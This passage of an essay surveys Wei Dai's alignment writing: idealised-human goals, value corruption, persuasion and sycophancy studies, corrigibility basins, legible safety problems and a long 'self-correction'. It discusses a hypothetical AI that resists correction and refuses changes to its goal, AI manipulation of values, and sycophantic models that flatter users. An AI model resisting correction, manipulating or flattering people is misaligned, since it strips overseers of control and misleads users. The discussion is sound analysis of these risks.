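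He also proposed a hybrid approach, in which the AI takes its final goal from idealised humans and uses real ones as a source of information. An idealised human might be a simulated brain in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and no powerful outsiders trying to manipulate it. The AI's goal would refer to the views such people would settle on after reflection. Computing those views isn't feasible at the start, so the designers give the AI a hint that it can serve the goal by learning from real people. If those people later become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealised humans would want.

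Shah first objected that sheltered people might judge worse than people who face a situation. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano replied that idealised humans can choose any experience they think would improve their views, and Dai added that they need not face strange experiences before they are ready. Shah withdrew the objection. Christiano acknowledged other difficulties, for example that idealised humans might guess they are in a simulation and behave differently. Another reader pointed out that the AI could probably predict such people only roughly, and that the predicted decisions could be worse than those of real people.

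A more serious drawback is that the hybrid AI resists correction. Dai wanted it to start protecting itself from real humans early, since they might become corrupt in ways it could not yet detect, and to refuse any attempt to change its final goal. If developers had described the idealised humans badly, they could then be unable to fix the mistake. Christiano suggested that an AI could instead be corrigible to idealised humans, and thought that IDA could produce one. Dai still saw some tension, because even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe.

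The remaining idea of the three concerns the kinds of thinking that AI speeds up. Computer scientists rank problems in a "polynomial hierarchy" by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. Low in the hierarchy are questions of the form

there is an x such that R(x)

where R is quick to check. A level higher are questions of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, R(x, y)

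Finding a design that passes a test resembles a problem low in the hierarchy, while finding an argument that survives every objection resembles one higher up. Dai thought several approaches to alignment would speed up progress most on the lower problems, which is bad if philosophy belongs higher up or outside the hierarchy. He imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is brilliant at designing weapons but only slightly better than humans at everything else. If several nations have this AI, they get nuclear weapons sooner, even though everyone would prefer that nobody had them. A reader asked why a corrigible AI wouldn't acquire the missing skills to serve its user better. Dai thought it might, or that AIs especially good at coordinating could agree not to build the weapons. He wrote that if all else failed, people might have to stop developing AI.

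### How a helpful AI could corrupt values by accident

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, published the same month, Dai described how an AI that is trying to help could still damage its users' values. It might give people power too quickly for their moral development to keep up, or put them in situations where their values give essentially random answers. It might offer options that are irresistible to some part of human motivation, like much stronger versions of addictive video games and social media. It might also honestly persuade them with bad philosophical arguments, as in the case he had put to Christiano.

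The danger increases when the AI searches for what people want. Dai compares this to a search for adversarial examples, the inputs that attackers construct to make a model fail. A simple model shows why. Let V(x) be how good option x would seem to a person after careful reflection, and e(x) the error in their immediate response to it:

response(x) = V(x) + e(x)

An AI that searches for the option a person rates highest will find some that are very good and some that the person badly overrates. The more options it searches, the larger the errors it can find. This does little harm if people make only small errors, but Dai thinks people judge well only within a small range of options, and that a powerful search will soon go beyond it.

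Dai granted that new technologies would create new addictions even without AI, but he expected AI to worsen the problem by developing such technologies faster than people learn to handle them. Christiano had told Dai under Armstrong's post that earlier social change might have altered values more than AI will. He saw no principled reason to expect the earlier changes to be good and those from AI to be bad. He expected both to be good on average, except that people lose the chance to let their values change in the way they would most endorse.

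The comparison is a good reason not to treat present values as if nothing had already altered them. It is less reassuring about AI, since large unendorsed changes in the past would show that values change easily. Those changes also took generations, and Dai is largely concerned about speed. Christiano's ranking and Dai's are both still guesses, because nobody has measured how much of the earlier change people would endorse on reflection.

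Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AIs until they no longer had these problems, so that the AIs would learn from them to consider whether humanity was ready for a technology. Dai worried that this would give the supervisors enough power to corrupt them. Christiano pointed out that training supervisors wouldn't be enough, because the AIs' users would still have weaknesses and nobody can replace them. He suggested studying the pressures that corrupt values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and choosing safer default settings for products that could manipulate people. He expected AIs to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

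### Deliberate manipulation

People may also use AI to change other people's values for their own benefit, even when the victims lose more than the manipulators gain. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because it is easy to measure whether manipulation has worked. An attacking AI can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to behave in ways more useful to the manipulator, and learn from the result. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. A person could cut off all outside contact, including with other humans, who might be passing on an AI's messages, but Dai thought this would badly harm the person's moral development.

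He expected a further advantage for AIs whose goals are simple, or whose users think their own values are simple. Such an AI has a clear set of values to protect and beliefs to spread. An AI serving someone with complicated values and many moral doubts has to leave that person open to persuasion, because some of the arguments they hear may be right.

Experiments have since confirmed that developers can train AI to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model. Further training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring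 the messages to each person had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

These results support Dai's claim that manipulation is easy to optimise, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can permanently corrupt values. A person may change their mind about a policy because they have learned a fact, without changing what they care about, and more than half of the effect faded within a month. The loss of accuracy is closer to what Dai feared, since few people would endorse a change of mind that rested on false claims. Years with a trusted assistant may also have a larger effect than a single conversation. To show lasting corruption, researchers would have to follow people for much longer and find out whether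 they reject the change once they know how it came about.

### Morality as a status game

In 2021 Dai questioned the assumption, made in the argument so far, that people want to get morality right and that AI might mislead them. He thought many alignment researchers pictured people as aware of their moral confusion and eager to reason their way out of it, which he considered true of moral philosophers and few others. He preferred the account in Will Storr's *The Status Game*, in which people display virtue to gain status in their group, and what counts as virtue varies widely between places and periods.

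Storr supports this with a study of organ donations in the United States, in which only 31 of 11,672 were anonymous. That is weak evidence, since donors may have other reasons for giving their names. His better evidence is how completely a moral outlook can take hold. The writer Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931, recalled that the universe suddenly made sense and that there was "an answer to every question". Dai has since described morality as a competitive game that often builds on some random or historically accidental feature of human values. He wondered what would happen when everyone had AI advisers to help them play. He wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which people solve alignment than of one in which an AI simply wipes out life.

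One commenter replied that philosophers play a status game too, in a group that rewards different behaviour. The commenter thought that people's real values are largely genetic and much of their moral talk is strategy, so an AI could give everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they liked. Dai asked what would stop people from filling their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to dominate. The commenter would forbid copying existing people without their consent, but admitted that this rule would allow newly created people of low status.

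To arrange these utopias, the commenter proposed having an AI bargain on everyone's behalf, with everyone dying if the bargaining fails. A difficulty is that some people care about how others live, and millions may want a hated celebrity to suffer. The commenter suggested editing such wishes out at first. If xᵢ is what person i experiences, y is everything that nobody observes, and uᵢ measures how much person i likes the whole outcome, the edited preference is

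uᵢ*(xᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ, y) over everyone else's experiences

so each person bargains as if everyone else were already living as that person would wish. The resulting agreement then becomes the fallback for another round that uses people's real preferences, and nobody has to accept less than the fallback gives them.

People could still lie about what they want, so the commenter proposed giving each person an AI lawyer to bargain as well as possible for them. Dai pointed out that a lawyer can gain by falsely claiming that its client considers some acceptable outcomes worse than death, because this leaves only outcomes the client prefers. Each lie slightly raises the chance that no agreement is possible, but the lawyer considers only its own client's loss. So when every lawyer does what is best for its client, there is still some chance that everyone dies. The commenter agreed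 that the solution was not very satisfactory, and suggested using perfect lie detectors or reading values directly from uploaded minds.

They also disagreed about how good a private utopia has to be. Dai guessed that the commenter's future lay about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, would use a linear scale, on which this future is almost as bad as extinction. The commenter, like most people, is not a utilitarian. Dai isn't one either, but he thinks he might turn out to be one after more reflection, and he wants a future that wouldn't be a huge disappointment in that case.

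Another reader expected people to improve their utopias over time, since they could change their minds with a superintelligent AI's help. Dai asked what would happen if people who asked the AI to make them more moral partly meant that they wanted fewer doubts about what they already believed. An obedient AI would then help them stop reflecting. This is the most worrying case in the discussion because it could happen without manipulation or misunderstanding. It is unclear how common such requests would be, and a reviewer of the post reasonably complained that Dai had not worked out a concrete scenario in which they lead to disaster.

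### Whether roughly right values would correct themselves

In 2022 Dai applied these doubts to Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, in which a nearly corrigible AI would help its overseer fix the AI's remaining errors. Dai observed that the overseer and the AI together also form an agent, and this agent may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. The overseer may give too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology, have no interest in arguments against it, or be careless about whether new experiences and changes to their own mind are safe. A corrigible AI corrects itself towards what the overseer wants, so it leads to good values only if the overseer's own errors also tend to shrink.

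Dai saw a dilemma for Christiano's argument. If human values have a broad basin of attraction, an AI that learned those values directly and acted on them could also start out slightly wrong and recover, so Christiano loses one reason for preferring corrigibility. If they have no such basin, a corrigible AI may serve mistaken values forever. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming people can be wrong about their own values.

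A commenter defended corrigibility by arguing that mistaken values are catastrophic only if they become permanent, and that a corrigible AI leaves room to change them. Dai answered that overseers with bad habits of reflection could make their mistakes permanent while the AI obeyed them. If an AI had learned those habits explicitly, people might at least be able to inspect them and see the danger.

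Dai's examples of bad habits included the way many powerful people prefer advisers who reinforce their beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found a similar preference in ordinary users. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. They also ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions soon after the exchange, so the results don't show a lasting change in values. But people who prefer advisers that agree with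 them will have fewer chances to discover their mistakes.

*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* is more optimistic and argues that even crude approximations to alignment should correct themselves, because misalignment in something people have built is a design flaw and so ought to be fixed. The argument uses almost no specific information about human values, so it applies widely. But Dai's question was about mistakes in the builders' own wishes, and the argument offers no obvious way to identify them.

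Another commenter proposed a test for human error based on evolution. By this test, a change has broken people if it leaves them unable to survive as hunter-gatherers, and an AI should give their opinions much less weight. The test would identify people who spend their lives stimulating their brains' pleasure centres, but not fanatics who could still survive as hunter-gatherers, and status games are more likely to produce fanatics.

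The most promising reply was that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, and that people could stay inside it if they were careful. On this view, they should build an AI that works out values roughly as humans do and keeps looking for mistakes in its own reasoning. If it started close enough to good reasoning, it might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. This amounts to solving metaphilosophy, and Dai asked how likely humanity was to take that much care. By his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people were working full time on metaphilosophy, or on how people want their values to change, in relation to AI risk. About ten years earlier, some people had expected such efforts to grow as advanced AI came closer. Dai saw this growth in parts of technical safety but not in work on these questions.

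## From solving problems to warning about them, 2023 to 2026

By September 2023 Dai was making little progress on metaphilosophy by himself. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he asked why almost nobody else was working on it, even as other parts of AI safety attracted money and talent. Even if people thought the problem was too hard, he would have expected more of them to at least warn others about it. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk that he could find, and nobody had mentioned the problem. He considered using his fame from cryptocurrency or funding a prize, but was reluctant, partly because he wanted the ideas to attract attention on their merits.

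Private conversations with four people had given Dai part of the answer. One expected the first advanced AI to gain a big lead and, if aligned, to make it possible to upload human minds, which could then do the philosophy. Another thought it would be fairly easy to make AI good at philosophy, but was too busy to publish their idea for how. A third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things. The fourth thought it important and neglected, but felt better suited to working on making AIs try to do what their users want.

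Dai has since suggested a historical cause. He thinks alignment researchers inherited from Yudkowsky the beliefs that academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs and that the problems are easy enough for researchers to solve along the way. Dai thinks the problems are hard. He compares AI companies, which employ hardly any professional philosophers, to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. One critic answered that philosophers had only lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. Another doubted this, because formalizing a philosophical problem tends to remove whatever made people care about it. The universal prior partly supports each side, since people could state its flaw precisely using mathematics but had to judge for themselves that it was a flaw.

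### Whether philosophy needs feedback from the world

A commenter on the 2023 post argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter was building a company and expected to learn more philosophy from that than from thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had ever succeeded this way. The commenter answered with the question of why people do things, and compared founding institutions to building particle accelerators, which physicists need to get evidence about fundamental questions.

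Why people do things is mostly a question for psychology. A founder may learn a lot about persuasion and planning from a failed company, but no business result shows whether insects deserve moral concern. The commenter's point is a good reason to distrust long philosophical arguments, but it doesn't help much in deciding between them.

The same commenter doubted that philosophy has a correct method but still thought some philosophy was better than the rest, just as some algorithms train neural networks better than others even though none is best for every network. On this view, good philosophy is whatever helps people solve the problems they care about. That standard works for people who already know what to care about, but this is one of the things Dai wants philosophy to find out.

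They also disagreed about urgency. The commenter expected everyone to die soon without rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and so put metaphilosophy second. Dai replied that death isn't the worst possible outcome. From a selfish point of view, he was slightly more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned only in a narrow technical sense than of dying. He also thought metaphilosophy was the least likely to do harm of the AI-related topics he could work on. The commenter respected this, but thought buying time was the best way to help philosophy too.

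### Why solving a safety problem could do harm

In November 2025 Dai learned that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He felt bad about it and didn't know why, since he had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field. He woke up one day with an explanation, which he published as *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers understand, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. They may well go ahead despite an illegible problem, because it is obscure to them or hidden by a common blind spot. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

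A simple model shows how the argument works. Let sⱼ be the date on which someone solves problem j. If leaders wait for every problem they understand, they deploy on the date

D = the latest sⱼ among the legible problems

An illegible problem i can then cause a disaster if sᵢ is later than D. Speeding up work on the last remaining legible problem brings D forward and leaves less time to solve problem i. If researchers make problem i legible, leaders will wait for it to be solved too, so deployment can't come before sᵢ. Dai therefore thinks making a problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks it above trying to solve illegible problems directly, since developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

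Under this model, the value of working on a problem can also change, because once an illegible problem becomes legible, solving it may hasten deployment while other problems remain illegible. Dai wants organisations to notice when this happens and change direction, though he expects their momentum to make this difficult. A commenter pointed out that problems usually become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem may be a good way to help others understand it.

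Dai attributes to Christiano the counterargument that some less legible problems depend on more legible ones, so researchers may have to align current models before they can learn to align much more powerful ones. This could justify work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai would ask how strong the dependency is, how promising the later methods are, and whether even less legible problems exist that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

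One commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai compared it to the familiar argument against making AI more capable. The commenter thought that case was different because capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly. Dai replied that even a very capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that people who build such AIs also say they are making something good. The comparison shows that the form of Dai's argument is respectable, but not that the effect on deployment outweighs the direct benefit of solving a problem. That depends on what leaders are waiting for.

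Another commenter doubted that they wait at all. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If competition makes leaders deploy by some date D₀ whatever the state of safety, the model becomes

D = the earlier of D₀ and the latest sⱼ among the legible problems

In that case, solving legible problems brings deployment forward only if leaders would otherwise have waited, and warnings delay it only until D₀. A chatbot's offensive remarks are a poor test of how leaders would treat a recognised risk of extinction, but the example shows that an obvious problem may not stop a deal.

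Another objection was that companies wouldn't use a solution to metaphilosophy even if they had one, because markets reward other things. Someone else replied that no company head wants to lose control of AI, since they would die too. That gives leaders a personal reason to wait for solutions to some safety problems, but much less reason to wait for an answer about ethics. Dai was unsure how much such conflicts come from opposed interests and how much from mistakes. He agreed that markets are a definite problem, and thought governments would have to override them through regulation or international agreements.

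### Dai's list of problems

Readers asked for examples, and a few days later Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which organises many years of his posts and comments. It begins with philosophical problems such as the foundations of probability and also covers conflicts between people's values, the corrupting effect of power, and the economics of a world with advanced AI.

One of the stranger entries concerns AIs that bargain over resources that may not exist. Suppose a deal involves a universe that is possible only if a distant digit of π is even. An AI that calculates the digit may find that there is nothing to bargain over, but one without enough computing power to do so has to treat the digit as something like a coin toss. A commenter suggested that if neither side could check the digit, both might agree to share.

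The commenter who had mentioned the Pentagon contract thought such problems could wait until people had an aligned AI to help with them, and suspected that legible problems are usually the important ones. In this commenter's view, the longer a problem goes without anyone describing a clear catastrophe it would cause, the more likely it is never to cause one. This is a sensible way to set priorities among the entries on the list, and it gives the π example low priority. It works less well for problems whose harm would look like success. If an AI gradually persuaded everyone to adopt a mistaken morality, they might report that all was well, so it would be hard to describe the catastrophe without first settling which morality was mistaken.

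Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining so many problems to everyone who needs to understand them. He saw his limited reach beyond LessWrong as the main weakness of his approach, and thought of having a language model turn his posts into a book. He suggested that it might be more effective to convince leaders of a single point: there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers understand, so it is very risky to base decisions on the legible problems alone. He also hoped that future AI advisers would understand the problems if they were good enough at philosophy.

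### Whether AI will be good at philosophy in time

In their June 2026 interview, Dai and Forethought's Fin Moorhouse discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai had warned of such a gap in 2019, reasoning that technical work has quick tests and paying customers. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, some with proofs that a computer can check. This fast progress matches the technical half of his forecast, but testing the other half requires measuring how well the same systems do philosophy. Scoring them by their agreement with human philosophers would mainly measure imitation.

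Dai himself has noted a reason the gap might close. Science and technology may have to wait for experimental results, while philosophy and strategy seemingly don't, so AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more. But experiments also expose errors, and without them AI could produce philosophy very quickly and still make little progress.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, though he grants that the biggest difficulty is that people generally can't verify the answers. He told Forethought that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He wants people to build AIs that they trust to do reflective moral philosophy, and he regards locking in present human values as a catastrophe. He and Moorhouse discussed training AIs with different rules for weighing evidence and argument, then checking whether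 they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be good evidence only if the AIs made their mistakes independently, and AIs that learn from much the same human writing may not. The two also discussed having AIs design the tests for other AIs, but Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough.

Dai's plan A is to pause or stop AI development, and he hopes that explaining the problem of philosophical competence will help bring this about. He treats making AI better at philosophy as part of plan B. He prefers a pause or stop because skills such as precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion are useful for almost everything, so training an AI in them may make it more dangerous before it becomes wise. He also thinks there may be too little time to improve its philosophy much, and that it is easier to make an AI *look* philosophically competent than to make it so, which would give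 people a false sense of security. He accepts that someone must eventually solve the problem, but would prefer to wait until humans are much smarter on average and understand philosophy better.

If a pause proves impossible, Dai thinks good strategic advice from AI may matter even more than good philosophy. Someone with a billion dollars for AI safety could ask a competent AI how to spend it and which questions to ask next. Leaders and the public would still have to see the advice and trust it, and different people might get very different answers from their AIs.

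Dai thinks the pause may have to last several decades, because defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and deciding how to treat AIs may require understanding consciousness. One commenter thought the world would manage a "speed bump" at most. Another doubted that decades would be enough to solve problems people have worked on for centuries. If the second commenter is right, even a successful pause would leave people wondering when they could safely end it.

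### The Long Self-Correction

Dai takes up this question in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026). He complains that the phrase "AI pause" leaves out how long the pause should last and what it is for. If the purpose is to make AI safer, it misses the deeper problem that humans are unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI, and as models for its values. The Long Reflection, in which a secure humanity would first work out its values, seems to him to imply that people mainly need more time to think, or aligned AIs to think for them. The Long Self-Correction is instead a long process of repairing human flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, and Dai warns that it may fail. He lists eight flaws:

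1. People have no workable moral framework. The main theories, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by the character they express, all have serious problems.
2. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are. Dai's examples include the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, which tried to do as much good as possible while assuming their own competence.
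4. Morality is in practice a status game, and in most places it discourages careful philosophy and strategy.
5. People care a great deal about power and status, which one person often gains at another's expense, but those planning for the long-term future rarely discuss this.
6. People are easy to manipulate and can also go astray unaided, for instance through flattery, infatuation, hero worship or plausible philosophical arguments.
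7. They don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know how to fix many of these flaws even in principle.
8. They don't see how human and AI safety problems interlock, and so put too much trust in partial solutions, such as making AI corrigible or helping the right people to win the race.

Dai chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence. He therefore left out ignorance and the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of people. A commenter thought coordination was the main obstacle, because no long process can begin without it. Leaving it out is a serious gap in the proposal, since every country and company able to build powerful AI would have to hold back, perhaps for generations.

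The same commenter rejected the idea that ethics is a research problem with a true answer, and saw morality as rules that helped groups survive and moral theories as rough summaries of those rules. But the commenter agreed that some questions need answers before anyone does something irreversible, so the objection would shorten Dai's list but leave the reason for it intact. The commenter also warned against treating the desire for status as a simple flaw, because it motivates much of what people do. Dai suspects that talking openly about status may make people more concerned with it, but he is unwilling to ignore the subject.

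His main hope rests on the progress that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on these flaws over a very long time. If people preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and give nobody the power to end it permanently, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe. One reader didn't find the progress mysterious, because a rich person in 2026 can pay for services for which a noble in 1526 might have used slaves, and being seen to do good has become more rewarding. The reader also noted that people who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it. If wealth and publicity explain most of the improvement, time alone won't bring much more. While the progress remains unexplained, nobody can be sure which conditions to preserve.

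Another reader worried that the result of any such process depends on its details. Someone who studies Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values from someone who studies them in the reverse order. The reader suggested slow deliberation among many different people, and not pursuing any one set of values too hard. People could begin with changes that almost nobody thinks are wrong, such as ending poverty.

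Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the Long Reflection in his book *The Precipice*, told Dai that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He too wants to continue the messy moral progress of the past few thousand years, and would add the scientific knowledge needed to understand what people can achieve. He had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws Dai described when he wrote the book, and was unsure how to make precise the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. He confirmed that he had imagined the process happening before superintelligence, with help from narrower tools such as theorem provers. Ideally it would last thousands of years, and he calculated that humanity could take up to millions before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

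Ord and Dai disagree about when humanity can be secure. Ord would first deal with the urgent risks and build good defences, then take time to think. Dai believes that lasting security can come only once the correction is largely complete, because even a humanity safe from every other danger might drift towards bad values it could no longer escape, or become overconfident and end the process early.

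Ord accepts that such traps may exist, and that removing them all first is a simplification. He expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and thinks a bad start is less likely to doom a process without a formal structure. The last three thousand years offer only limited support for this, because nobody in that time had the technology to make a moral mistake permanent for everyone. Ord would delay such technologies until people could show that the risk was low or unavoidable, or find a safer version. Dai's process also depends on keeping these technologies out of use, so it needs some of Ord's security from the beginning.
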